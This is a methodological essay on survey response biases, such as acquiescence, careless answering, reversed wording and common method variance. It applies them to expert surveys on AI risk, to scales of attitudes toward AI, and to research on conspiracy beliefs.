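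The paper plots how two of the nine statements correlate with each of the others. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about has an average correlation of +0.27 with the other four statements that suggest less worry, and −0.28 with three opposed statements (all but the one about moral patients). The magnitudes are almost equal, so there is no sign of acquiescence. For the statement about moral patients, the corresponding averages are +0.19 and −0.09, which would mean that acquiescence added about 0.05.

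The *p*-values in the plots imply that only about 82 people answered these questions. With so few, chance could easily move each estimate of acquiescence by about 0.04, which is enough to explain the 0.05. But an effect of 0.15 on the first statement's correlations would be easy to detect.

The method could still understate acquiescence, because it assumes that belief produces equally strong correlations between like-worded statements and between opposed ones. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" comes close to contradicting "researchers should be concerned", but has no such direct connection to whether we can turn an AI off. If belief alone produced correlations of +0.17 between like-worded statements and −0.38 between opposed ones, acquiescence of 0.10 would give exactly the averages in the plots. The two plots also leave out all ten correlations among the five statements that define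 the clusters. Field posted further plots online, and repeating the calculation for those ten correlations would be a better test.

The averages in the first table allow a cruder check. *Time Stability of Acquiescence as Estimated by Manifest and Latent Approaches* (Havan, Kohút and Halama, 2022) describes a "manifest" approach, which measures acquiescence by how far answers depart from the middle of the scale. In Field's survey, the statements that suggest less worry average 2.82 and the others average 3.30. The midpoint between these is 3.06, barely above the neutral 3, so the group as a whole was not especially inclined to agree. However, a mixture of habitual agreers and habitual disagreers would give the same average and still inflate the correlations between statements worded in the same direction.

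### Agreeing that the risk is overstated and that researchers should worry

In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If both figures cover the same people, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements (43 + 77 − 100 = 20). If the two answers were unrelated, about 33% would be expected to agree with both.

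Some of these people may have been agreeing out of habit, but a person could also hold both views after careful thought. Whether a risk is overstated depends on what other people say about it. Someone who hears colleagues predict near-certain doom may think the real figure is 5% and still want researchers to work on it. The statement about researchers' concern also doesn't specify which catastrophes it covers. One respondent wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. That person could consistently agree with both statements.

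Answers to open-ended questions make this more plausible, since such questions give respondents no statement to agree with. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The centre reports "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. We can infer little from people's biggest worry about whether they have smaller ones, but the result is consistent with many researchers both being concerned about AI and thinking that others exaggerate the existential danger.

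By the same arithmetic, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This overlap is harder to explain, though these people might have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. The most revealing pair of statements is probably "tools without their own goals or drives" and "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge", which contradict each other for sufficiently advanced AIs. The published totals of 37% and 51% add up to less than 100%, so only the individual answers could show how many people agreed with both.

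### What acquiescence could not easily produce

Field deliberately included statements worded in both directions, which many surveys don't do. This makes it possible to check for acquiescence. He also compared the answers with facts about the respondents that did not come from agree–disagree questions.

The best evidence of this kind comes from comparing occupations. Safety researchers scored 2.0 points lower than people in industry on the statement that risks are overstated and 1.0 point higher on the one about researchers' concern. If they were simply less inclined to agree with statements, they should have scored lower on both. But the comparison is fragile. All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They also agreed slightly more than people in industry that safety work wastes time, which is implausible as a finding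 about safety researchers.

Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study. Including them strengthens the overall correlations, as pooling experts with superforecasters does. If they made up 7 of 82 respondents, their distinctive answers alone would contribute about 0.14 to the correlation between "overstated" and "we can always just turn off our AIs", and about −0.09 to the correlation between "overstated" and researchers' concern. These contributions reflect a real difference of opinion, but their size depends on how many safety researchers Field recruited.

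Respondents also chose whether AGI should be built as fast as possible, soon, eventually or never. Those who chose "soon" gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who chose "never". Acquiescence is unlikely to produce that gap, because none of the timing options amounts to saying yes. A wish to appear consistent within one questionnaire could contribute to it.

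Familiarity with safety concepts was measured in a format closer to that of the statements, because respondents rated their own knowledge on a five-point scale and were not tested. However, people who said they knew more about "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Someone who chooses high answers everywhere would claim more knowledge *and* agree more that the risks are overstated, which would push the correlation upwards. The same habit could exaggerate any positive link between familiarity and worry, so the negative correlations are more trustworthy. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, which is some evidence against a general tendency to claim knowledge,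 since that would have raised both kinds of familiarity.

Respondents rated the nine statements again after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random, about AI or the dangers of technology. Their answers hardly changed, which Field considers support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". This support is weak because a stable answering habit would also lead people to give the same answers a few minutes later, and five minutes of reading might not change many experts' minds anyway.

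Extreme responding can explain very little of the network. Most statements had averages near 3, the midpoint of the scale, and exaggerating answers around the midpoint creates a correlation between two statements only when both averages are well away from it. The pair most susceptible to this effect is "safety work wastes time" and researchers' concern. If people multiplied their distance from the midpoint by a personal factor with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the tournament example, that correlation would shift by only about −0.05.

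### Positive and negative factors in scales of attitudes to AI

Psychologists have found similar clusters with much larger samples. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements. Two of them, as given in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, are "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier" and "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister".

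Researchers analyse such scales by looking for factors, hypothetical common causes inferred from groups of correlated answers. The favourable and unfavourable GAAIS statements form separate factors, so researchers usually report two scores. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found both factors again in a ten-statement version, using samples totalling 1,406 people in the UK. They regard ambivalence, such as finding AI both useful and sinister, as a real feature of public opinion that a scale should capture. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* supports the same structure and likewise argues that parts of one person's attitude can be independent or even conflict.

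But acquiescence would produce two factors even without ambivalence. Before the analysis, researchers reverse the scores of the unfavourable statements so that a high score always means a favourable attitude. The invented correlations of +0.55 and −0.25 then become 0.55 within each group of statements and 0.25 between the groups. If an analyst fits one factor to each group, the two factors will correlate at 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45. This looks like two loosely related attitudes, although the people in the example differ only in a single belief and in how readily they agree with statements.

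Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, suspected a similar problem with GAAIS, whose two subscales they thought might just be opposite ends of one spectrum. Their own scale, ATTARI-12, has six favourable and six unfavourable statements. They tested it on 490 Americans and compared several statistical models using the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit. A model with a single general attitude fit poorly, at 0.85. Allowing for the difference between thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour raised this only to 0.89. Adding a factor for the negatively worded statements raised it to 0.98.

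General attitude accounted for 79% of the variation that the answers shared, and wording accounted for the other 21%. The factor loadings that Stein and colleagues report imply that two negatively worded statements typically correlate at about 0.60, with 0.25 of that coming from the wording factor. But two positively worded statements also correlate at about 0.60, while a positive and a negative statement correlate at about −0.46 before reverse-scoring. Acquiescence that added just 0.07 to every correlation would explain the same averages without a separate effect of negative wording.

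The table applies the same arithmetic to each set of data. The first row is invented.

| Data | Like-worded | Opposed | Due to belief | Added by acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | +0.55 | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Field, "AGI is too far away" | +0.27 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Field, "moral patients" | +0.19 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| ATTARI-12, United States | +0.60 | −0.46 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
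| ATTARI-12, China | about +0.34 | −0.16 to −0.21 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

The Chinese figures are approximate and come from the factor results in Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*. In this study of 920 undergraduates, the 12 statements split exactly by the direction of their wording into two factors, with a correlation between 0.44 and 0.61. Li and colleagues suggest that the split arose because students organise their attitudes around positive and negative feelings. They didn't test a model with one general attitude and a wording factor, so their results can't show which explanation fits better.

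The researchers checked for common method bias with Harman's test, which looks for a single factor that dominates all the answers. The largest factor accounted for only 26% of the variation, so they concluded that bias was unlikely to be serious. But this test is a poor way to find acquiescence in a scale whose statements are worded in opposite directions, because acquiescence splits those statements into two groups and makes a single dominant factor less likely.

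Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, tested a Polish version on 332 people. A one-factor model again fitted inadequately, but a model that combined a general attitude with factors for wording and for the different parts of an attitude fitted very well. Juranek and Pochwatko excluded people who failed an attention check, including 42% of those from one survey platform. The check was an instruction to select "strongly agree", so anyone who chose that answer for every item would have passed.

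Some short scales cannot distinguish acquiescence from a favourable view of AI. The first draft of the scale described in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* had five statements, including one that the researchers scored in reverse to reduce response bias. The final version has only four, all favourable to AI.

Acquiescence may not explain the wording factors. Real ambivalence would also weaken the correlations between opposed statements, as would careless readers who miss that a statement is unfavourable. Factor analysis can't separate these explanations when every favourable opinion is worded as praise and every unfavourable one as criticism. To separate them, a scale would also need negated statements such as "AI is not sinister", or researchers could randomly reverse a question, as some have done for conspiracy beliefs.

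If acquiescence explains the whole pattern, the 0.07 to 0.09 it adds to the correlation between like-worded statements matters more when beliefs are only loosely connected. It would have raised that correlation by about an eighth in the American data, from 0.53 to 0.60, but by a quarter to a third in the Chinese data. Field's experts are a different population from both, and the individual answers to his nine statements would give a better estimate of the effect for them than either dataset does.

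## Reversed questions about conspiracy beliefs: a test for acquiescence

Researchers can tell acquiescence from mixed feelings much more easily if they randomly give some people a statement and others its opposite. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, did this with 53 questions about conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts. They ran six surveys between 2016 and 2021, three in the United States (4,841 people) and three in China (3,192).

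### One claim in two versions

One question concerned Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate in the 2016 US presidential election. Some respondents read that, two days before the vote, the FBI director told Congress that newly found emails had changed his conclusion that she should face no charges, and 44% called the statement true. Others read that the emails had *not* changed his conclusion, and 11% called that statement false. Both answers express the same belief, so the two percentages should differ only by chance. The 33-point gap indicates acquiescence.

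Hill and Roberts correct for this by taking the midpoint, here 27.5%, as the share of people who believe the claim. Half the gap, 16.5 points, is then the amount that acquiescence adds in one version and subtracts in the other. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption that acquiescence shifts both versions equally, and they advise researchers to also report the results for each version.

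The midpoint may still be too high. Suppose that some people say "true" to whichever version they get, nobody says "false" to both, and everyone else is consistent. The figures then imply that 11% believe the claim, 56% reject it, and 33% would agree with either version. The midpoint counts half of that last group as believers.

Of the 53 questions, 52 had a gap in the direction that acquiescence predicts. In China, the two versions of a claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States differed by 43 points. In the United States, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the reversed statement that they need not accept one. Some gaps were tiny, including the one for a claim that the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon.

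### Ideology, education and 14 wrong numbers

Acquiescence can also distort the correlation between a belief and a personal characteristic if some kinds of people acquiesce more than others. Suppose that 20% of strong ideologues and 20% of moderates believe a rumour, and that acquiescence shifts the ideologues' answers by 15 points and the moderates' by 5. With the original wording, 35% of ideologues and 25% of moderates will appear to believe the rumour. With the reversed wording, 5% of ideologues and 15% of moderates will appear to believe it, so the ideologues will seem more sceptical. Averaging the two versions gives the correct 20% for both groups.

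Hill and Roberts concluded that something like this happens in research on conspiracy beliefs. In their 2020 American survey, very conservative and very liberal respondents acquiesced more than others. People also tended to believe news stories that suited their politics, but for the best-known fake stories, the link between politics and belief was 45% weaker with the reversed wording. If the true link lies midway between the two estimates, the original wording overstated it by nearly 30%. They propose assigning the versions at random and weighting them equally, or fitting a regression that separately estimates how acquiescence varies with ideology.

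Hill and Roberts had also reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as survey researchers have since the 1960s, but their result came from a coding error. Lucid, the online marketplace that supplied the respondents, had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 people as −3105 on an eight-step scale. Those 14 values made up more than 99.9% of the variation in recorded education, so the analysis had in effect compared 14 people with everyone else. When Hill and Roberts (2025) removed the values in a correction, the relationship reversed, and more educated people seemed to acquiesce more.

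In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) had found the error and thought the corrected result was just as odd. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people from Lucid and 3,036 from Bovitz, a better panel, and added eight questions about the 2024 election. The table gives the gap between versions in percentage points, with "not sure" counted as half an endorsement.

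| | Lucid, 2020 | Lucid, 2025 | Bovitz, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between versions | 14.7 | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Change in the gap per step of education | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 |

The link with education reappeared on Lucid but not on Bovitz, where the researchers could check people's stated education against the company's records. Cruz and colleagues blame inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom falsely claim a postgraduate degree and then agree with any statement. One new question was about a rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Among self-described postgraduates on Lucid, the two versions differed by nearly 25 points. If real postgraduates showed no gap, about a quarter of that group would have to be impostors who agree with everything.

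Attention checks helped only partly. On Lucid, the gap grew by 3.6 points per step of education among people who failed every check and by 0.8 points among those who passed them all. Cruz and colleagues also considered whether educated people defer to researchers on details they only partly remember, but acquiescence was unrelated to political knowledge.

Neither result about education is reliable, because the original came from a coding error and its replacement probably came from bad respondents. The main finding, that reversing a statement changes how many people seem to believe it, held up in both replications, although the average gap on the better panel was only a third of the original.

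The claim about ideologues is less secure than the main finding. Hill and Roberts say that correcting the education data made no substantive difference to this claim, but it rests on the same Lucid sample, and the replication was designed to test education. Careless respondents may also tick the ends of the ideology scale, "very conservative" and "very liberal", at random. Carelessness less easily explains why acquiescence was stronger for stories that suited a respondent's politics, since someone who agrees with everything should agree equally with both sides' rumours.

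The difference between a gap of 15 points and one of 5 matters for correlations between beliefs. Suppose that the whole gap comes from a share *a* of respondents who agree with every statement, and that a share *b* of the others believe each of two unrelated claims. The correlation between the two answers is then:

*r = a(1 − b) / (a + (1 − a)b)*

If 20% of the others believe each claim, *r* is 0.38 when 15% agree with everything and 0.17 when 5% do. The correlation is larger for rarer beliefs. If only 5% of the others believe each claim, *r* is 0.49 even when just 5% agree with everything. These are upper limits for a given gap, because the same gap could come from different people agreeing on different questions, which would create no correlation.

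### Careless answers

Careless responding means answering without reading or thinking. An acquiescent person may read "AI could cause human extinction", find it plausible and lean towards yes, while a careless one may not notice that the question is about AI. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness. Careless people may answer at random, choose the same answer all the way down the page, or give a string of yeses that looks exactly like acquiescence.

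Much of the yes-saying in cheap online polls seems to be of this kind. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans recruited through channels such as online advertising. In that survey, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had made up. 7% said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. That figure fell to 1% after Pew removed everyone who had failed at least one of four trap questions.

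That drop is partly automatic, because respondents failed the trap questions by answering yes, so removing those who failed would also remove people who tend to say yes but answer sincerely. A comparison of panels in an earlier Pew study is better evidence. In opt-in samples, 8% of people said yes to at least ten of sixteen questions, compared with 1% to 2% in panels that recruit by random sampling.

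Careless answers can strengthen correlations as well as weaken them. Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015) showed this in *Insufficient Effort Responding* with a personality questionnaire, a simulation and a survey of employees. Researchers had long treated carelessness as noise that weakens correlations. Careless answers to rating scales tend to average near the midpoint, so they affect correlations much as default answers of 50% do. They push the correlation between two questions up if attentive people's averages on both are well to the same side of the midpoint, and down if the averages are on opposite sides. If both averages are at the midpoint, carelessness only adds noise.

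The next table gives an example with invented numbers. On a five-point scale, 10% of respondents answer at random, and the attentive respondents' answers have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Attentive averages on the two questions | Observed *r* if the attentive answers are unrelated | Observed *r* if they correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 and 4.5 | −0.21 | 0.09 |

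Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues found the same pattern in psychiatric questionnaires (*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, 2023). They included absurd items in the questionnaires they gave to 386 online participants, and 22% endorsed at least one. Most attentive people reported few symptoms of hypomania, with an average score of 3.9, while careless people averaged 10.2. On a questionnaire about worry, which is more common, the averages were much closer, at 4.8 and 6.7. Careless people also did worse on a learning task, so hypomania appeared to go with poor learning until the researchers excluded the careless participants. Such false findings are more likely in bigger samples, because the spurious correlation is easier to detect.

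Forecasts of extinction are like rare symptoms in this respect, because most people give low numbers. Suppose that attentive people's answers to two unrelated questions about extinction average 10%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that one respondent in ten types random numbers between 0 and 100. The answers to the two questions will correlate at about 0.34. Careless people may answer less randomly on a slider, however. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection in Visual Analogue Scale* estimated that 8% of respondents to one set of slider questions were careless, and that their average answer was about 35% of the way along from the left. If careless answers about extinction followed that pattern, the correlation would be about 0.15.

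In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) found that careless answers lowered correlations in a survey of 1,112 Turkish students. The students rated statements about sustainable development, and 11% failed to follow an instruction to tick "neutral". Removing these students modestly strengthened the sustainability scale's correlations with scales of social responsibility and commitment to volunteering. The sustainability scale included reverse-keyed items, which are worded so that agreement expresses the opposite view from the other items. Careless answers to these items pulled students' total scores towards the middle.

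### The costs of reversing a statement

Reverse-keyed items expose acquiescence, but some people misread them. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes respondents who infer a questionnaire's topic from the instructions or first items and then answer based on what they expect each item to say, which makes it easy to miss a "not".

When respondents miss the "not" in a reversed question, their mistakes can either hide acquiescence or look like it. Suppose that 10% of people believe a claim and that one person in five misses the "not". The reversed question will then give an estimate of 26% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90). Acquiescence lowers the estimate, so the two errors partly cancel out. If 90% believe the claim, the estimate will be 74%, which looks like acquiescence. Hill and Roberts printed "DID NOT" in capitals in many of their American questions,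 which should have reduced the problem.

Some statements also have no exact opposite. Hill and Roberts found a gap in the wrong direction, of 12.5 points, on only one question, an American one about the attacks of September 11, 2001. The original statement was that US officials planned the attacks because they wanted a war in the Middle East. The reversed statement was that officials tried to prevent the attacks and did not want a war. Anyone who thinks the government was negligent, or was eager for war for other reasons, can reject both. When Hill and Roberts kept only the 35 questions with exact opposites, every gap was in the expected direction.

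Careless answers to reversed items can also make one attitude look like two. Ertuna and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10% of respondents answered the reversed items carelessly. This was enough for factor analysis to reject a correct model with one underlying attitude and produce a spurious factor for the reversed items. Carelessness could also explain the separate factors for positive and negative statements in scales of attitudes to AI. Of the 36 items in the Turkish data, the ten most affected by carelessness included all six reversed items.

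A researcher could avoid the problem by not asking people to agree or disagree. For example, "The risks from AI are overstated" could become "How large are the risks from AI?", with options from "none" to "very large". Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) argue for such direct questions in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*. But *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), which compares both kinds of question in a large American election study, points out that there is little evidence that direct questions produce better data.

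Direct questions also have biases. The same election study now asks people which of two opposing statements is more likely to be true, and then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts found that, among people who thought Russia had tried to interfere in the 2016 election, 24% chose "extremely" confident when that option was listed last and 32% when it was listed first. If some people habitually pick options near the top of a list, their answers could correlate for that reason, much as they do with acquiescence, unless researchers vary the order.

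Using equal numbers of positive and reversed statements is the usual compromise. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reported 160 tests on agree–disagree scales and found that acquiescence could severely distort the relationships between attitudes and sometimes reverse their sign. The estimates changed with both the balance of the statements and the statistical model, so balancing a scale isn't enough by itself to correct for acquiescence.

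### Asking for the chance of survival

Hill and Roberts also tested a format close to that of most AI forecasts. They asked people how likely various political facts were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, and paid for accuracy. Reversing the statements still shifted the average answer by 6 to 46 points. The largest shift was on a question about a proposed cut to food stamps. One group rated how likely the cut was to be more than $60 billion, the other how likely it was to be less, and their average answers added up to 146%.

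Researchers could also test for acquiescence by reversing a question about AI. Half of the respondents would give the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the other half the probability that it will not. If the two averages add up to more than 100%, people are leaning towards whatever the question proposes, or towards high numbers in general. The extinction wording might also make disaster easier to imagine, so a large total would not prove acquiescence. The reversed question also has to state the exact opposite, because wording such as "humanity will flourish" would repeat the mistake in the question about September 11.

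If a survey covers two or more dangers, the researchers could reverse each question independently, so that some people give the chance of extinction from AI and the chance of surviving nuclear war. They would then subtract the survival answers from 100. Suppose that beliefs about the two dangers are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a habit of giving high numbers adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. After the subtraction, answers to two extinction questions will correlate at +0.20, and answers to an extinction question and a survival question will correlate at −0.20. A real link between the beliefs would produce correlations of the same sign in both cases.

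The test would miss any habit that is symmetrical around 50%. Someone who answers 50% by default implies a 50% risk of extinction under either wording, and someone who avoids extremes might write 10% for extinction or 90% for survival, which imply the same risk. Misreading would also inflate correlations between answers. Suppose 2% of respondents miss the "not" in two survival questions about different dangers, and so seem to expect extinction at 95% in both. If everyone else's implied risks of extinction from the two dangers are unrelated and average 5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the answers across all respondents will correlate at about 0.6.

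Findings from paid public panels may not apply to AI experts. Researchers whom a survey team contacts by name because of a published paper did not have to invent qualifications to take part, and they have little reason to rush through questionnaires for rewards. Surveys of the public's views on AI are much more exposed to this kind of fraud. But experts can be busy or bored, and some will have no settled opinion about the end of the century. The 5-point gap on Bovitz is probably a better estimate for experts than the 15-point gap on Lucid, although those respondents were judging political rumours about the past.

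## How much correlation shared methods add in other research

Researchers who study personality and behaviour at work have tried since the 1980s to estimate how much of the variation in their data comes from the method of measurement. Nobody appears to have done this for AI forecasts, so these are the obvious figures to borrow, but they range from about 7% to 32%. If two answers have a correlation of 0.45, a shared method could account for little of it at the low end of that range and most of it at the high end.

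### Two beliefs in two formats

Most of the estimates come from multitrait–multimethod designs. As an invented example, suppose a survey asks people how dangerous AI and nuclear war are, once in percentages and once with agree–disagree statements, so that it measures two beliefs by two methods. The two beliefs correlate at 0.3, and every answer has a loading of 0.8 on the belief it measures. The loading on response habit is 0.5 for the percentages and 0.3 for the agreement ratings.

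| | AI, percentage | Nuclear war, percentage | AI, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, percentage | **0.44** | | |
| AI, agreement | 0.64 | 0.19 | |
| Nuclear war, agreement | 0.19 | 0.64 | **0.28** |

The bold cells show method variance because they compare different dangers in the same format. Where both the danger and the format differ, the correlation is only 0.19, all of it from belief. Subtracting 0.19 from the bold figures leaves 0.25 for percentages and 0.09 for agreement, the squares of the two habit loadings. The correlations of 0.64 show that both formats measure much the same belief about each danger.

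The subtraction underestimates the effect of habit if one habit affects both formats. If the habits for percentages and agreement ratings correlate at 0.5, the correlations of 0.19 between formats rise to 0.27. Habit then seems to add only 0.17 to the correlations between percentages and almost nothing to those between agreement ratings.

For a larger table, researchers usually fit a statistical model with a factor for each trait and each method. James Conway, a panelist in Brannick and colleagues, says the model many consider closest to ideal is often hard to estimate without a very large sample. A model that is easier to estimate assumes the methods are unrelated, which can bias the results.

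### The pooled estimates

In their 2024 review, Podsakoff and colleagues list seven analyses that pool such data. Cote and Buckley (1987) used 70 tables of correlations from marketing, psychology, sociology, education and business. Doty and Glick (1998), in *Common Methods Bias*, analysed all 28 tables that six social science journals published over 12 years. Lance, Dawson and colleagues (2010), in *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions*, used 18 tables from research on organisations.

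The last two columns of the next table are calculated from these results with the decomposition formula, assuming that trait and method each affect all answers equally.

| Analysis | Trait | Method | Random error | Observed *r* if the true correlation is 0 | True correlation if the observed *r* is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cote and Buckley | 42% | 26% | 32% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Doty and Glick | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
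| Lance and colleagues | 40% | 18% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Average of all seven | 41% | 24% | 33% | 0.24 | 0.51 |

An observed correlation of 0.45 could therefore be much too high, about right or much too low, depending on which analysis best describes the survey.

Lance and colleagues found that random error almost completely offset the inflation from shared methods. With their percentages, the two effects cancel exactly at a true correlation of 0.30. With Doty and Glick's, they cancel at 0.59, so true correlations below that come out too high. Doty and Glick estimated the bias in observed relationships at 26%, which they considered a cause for concern but not enough to invalidate many findings. Even if the effects cancel on average, they can badly distort a particular result. By Lance and colleagues' figures, a true correlation of zero would appear as 0.18, and one of 0.60 would appear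 as 0.42.

Some later estimates are lower. Zhu and Li (2019), in a Chinese-language review, cite studies that attribute between 6.6% and 16% of the total variation to common method variance. One of these, Malhotra, Kim and Patil's *Common Method Variance in IS Research* (2006), surveyed 227 people and found that method variance was present but did not cause substantial bias.

This variation may also not all come from the method. Many studies treat different raters, such as a person's manager and colleagues, as different methods. Charles Lance objects that a manager and a colleague may see different but equally real sides of someone's work. If so, part of the variance attributed to the method is information about the person.

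Averages also hide large differences between questions. Ketokivi and Schroeder (2004), another of the seven analyses, used ratings of 164 factories by their managers and other staff. The method accounted for 4% of the variation in ratings of price, 25% in ratings of product quality and 23% in ratings of product features. By the decomposition formula, a shared rater would add about 0.24 to the correlation between quality and features but 0.10 to the one between price and quality.

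### The dispute over its importance

Paul Spector makes his "urban legend" argument in *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006). He sees little evidence that a method by itself inflates correlations to any significant degree, and would drop the term "common method variance."

Podsakoff and colleagues think the problem is serious and widespread. They collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) and compared those where one person supplied both measures with those where different people did. On average, the correlations were 1.6 to 2.5 times as high when one person supplied both, depending on whether the measures concerned good or bad things.

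This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because other people often know less about what the researcher wants to measure. Lance recalls reviewing a paper in which employees' answers correlated at 0.33 with their own description of their work environment but at only 0.16 with a coworker's description. The employees' answers may have shared a bias, or the coworkers may have known less about the employees' situation.

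Podsakoff and colleagues also report that, across reviews covering almost 13,000 articles, an average of nearly 70% of studies used designs susceptible to the bias. This figure doesn't measure how many studies have misleading results.

In an experiment on question order by Weijters and colleagues (2009), questions about unrelated subjects correlated at 0.04 when they were six places apart and at 0.09 when they were next to each other. Podsakoff and colleagues emphasise that the correlation more than doubled, but 0.09 is still tiny. If a method accounted for a quarter of the variation in every answer and pushed all answers in the same direction, even distant questions should have correlated at about 0.25.

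Biases in particular studies can be much larger. Podsakoff and colleagues cite an analysis by Harris and Bladen (1994) in which controlling for the effects of wording reduced the average correlation between job stress and job satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.21. In another study, the correlation between ratings of an outcome's favourability and its fairness was 0.10 when the surrounding questions were positive and 0.50 when they were negative. These results also fit Spector's view that bias depends on the subject and the questions.

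The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Larry Williams, who co-wrote the 2024 review, also worked with Spector on *A New Perspective on Method Variance* (Spector, Rosen and colleagues, 2019). Podsakoff and colleagues accept that a method can affect some measures more than others, and Spector accepts that answers can share biases. Both would rather prevent bias through study design than rely on a routine statistical test.

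Podsakoff and colleagues and Spector mainly disagree about the burden of proof. Podsakoff and colleagues think a shared method is reason enough to distrust a correlation, so researchers should take precautions. Spector thinks a critic should have to name the bias and explain why it would affect those particular measures. Critics of AI surveys can already name biases, since people may default to 50% or avoid very small probabilities. But they can't say how large these biases are, and they can't work that out from an average from workplace research.

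### Harman's single-factor test

Researchers often try to rule out method bias after collecting responses. Fuller and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods variance detection in business research*, found that many business researchers check for it but almost none report a problem. One reason may be that the most common check, Harman's single-factor test, is very easy to pass.

If the largest factor accounts for less than half of the variation in all the answers, researchers usually conclude that bias is not a serious concern.

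Suppose a survey contains ten questions about unrelated beliefs, and a shared habit makes every pair of answers correlate at 0.24. The largest factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.24)/10, or about 32% of the variation. This is below the 50% threshold, so the survey passes even though every correlation in it is spurious. The habit would have to produce correlations of about 0.44 before the survey failed. But if the ten answers correlate at 0.50 because of a real shared belief, the factor accounts for 55% and the survey fails without any method bias.

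The test makes even less sense with only two questions, because the largest factor always accounts for at least half of the variation. The test also doesn't correct for shared method variance. Podsakoff and colleagues strongly recommend that researchers stop using it.

### The marker-variable adjustment

A marker item is a question unrelated to the survey's subject, asked in the same format as the other questions to reveal answering habits. For example, a survey of AI risk might include a question about the probability that biologists will discover a new species of large mammal within ten years. If answers to this question correlate with answers about AI, the most likely explanation is that the same answering habit affected both.

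Lindell and Whitney (2001) proposed using the marker to adjust other correlations. If *r* is the observed correlation between two answers and *m* is the marker's correlation with them, the adjustment is:

*adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)*

If the observed correlation is 0.45 and the marker correlation is 0.15, the corrected correlation is (0.45 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.35. Subtracting 0.15 removes the correlation attributed to habit, and dividing by 0.85 allows for the smaller amount of variation left in each answer.

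This adjustment works only if habit affects the marker as strongly as it affects the other answers. Suppose habit has a loading of 0.5 on two AI questions but only 0.25 on the marker, a question about mammals, perhaps because people find mammals easier to think about. The marker will correlate with the AI answers at about 0.13, and the adjustment will lower the correlation between the two AI answers from 0.45 to 0.37. Removing the full effect of habit would lower it to 0.27.

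For probabilities, the adjustment can go in the wrong direction. If the marker is about something most people expect to happen, stretching of log-odds could give it a correlation of, say, −0.10 with extinction forecasts. The formula would then raise the correlation between two extinction forecasts from 0.45 to 0.50, although stretching had already inflated it.

The adjustment also leaves random error in place, so it can make a roughly correct estimate less accurate. In the earlier example, with loadings of 0.8 for belief and 0.4 for habit, a true correlation of 0.50 appeared as 0.48. A perfect marker would correlate with both answers at 0.16, and the adjusted figure would be 0.38. With those loadings, the adjustment makes the estimate less accurate whenever the true correlation is above about 0.27. The adjustment is therefore more useful for checking whether any correlation remains than for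 estimating its strength.

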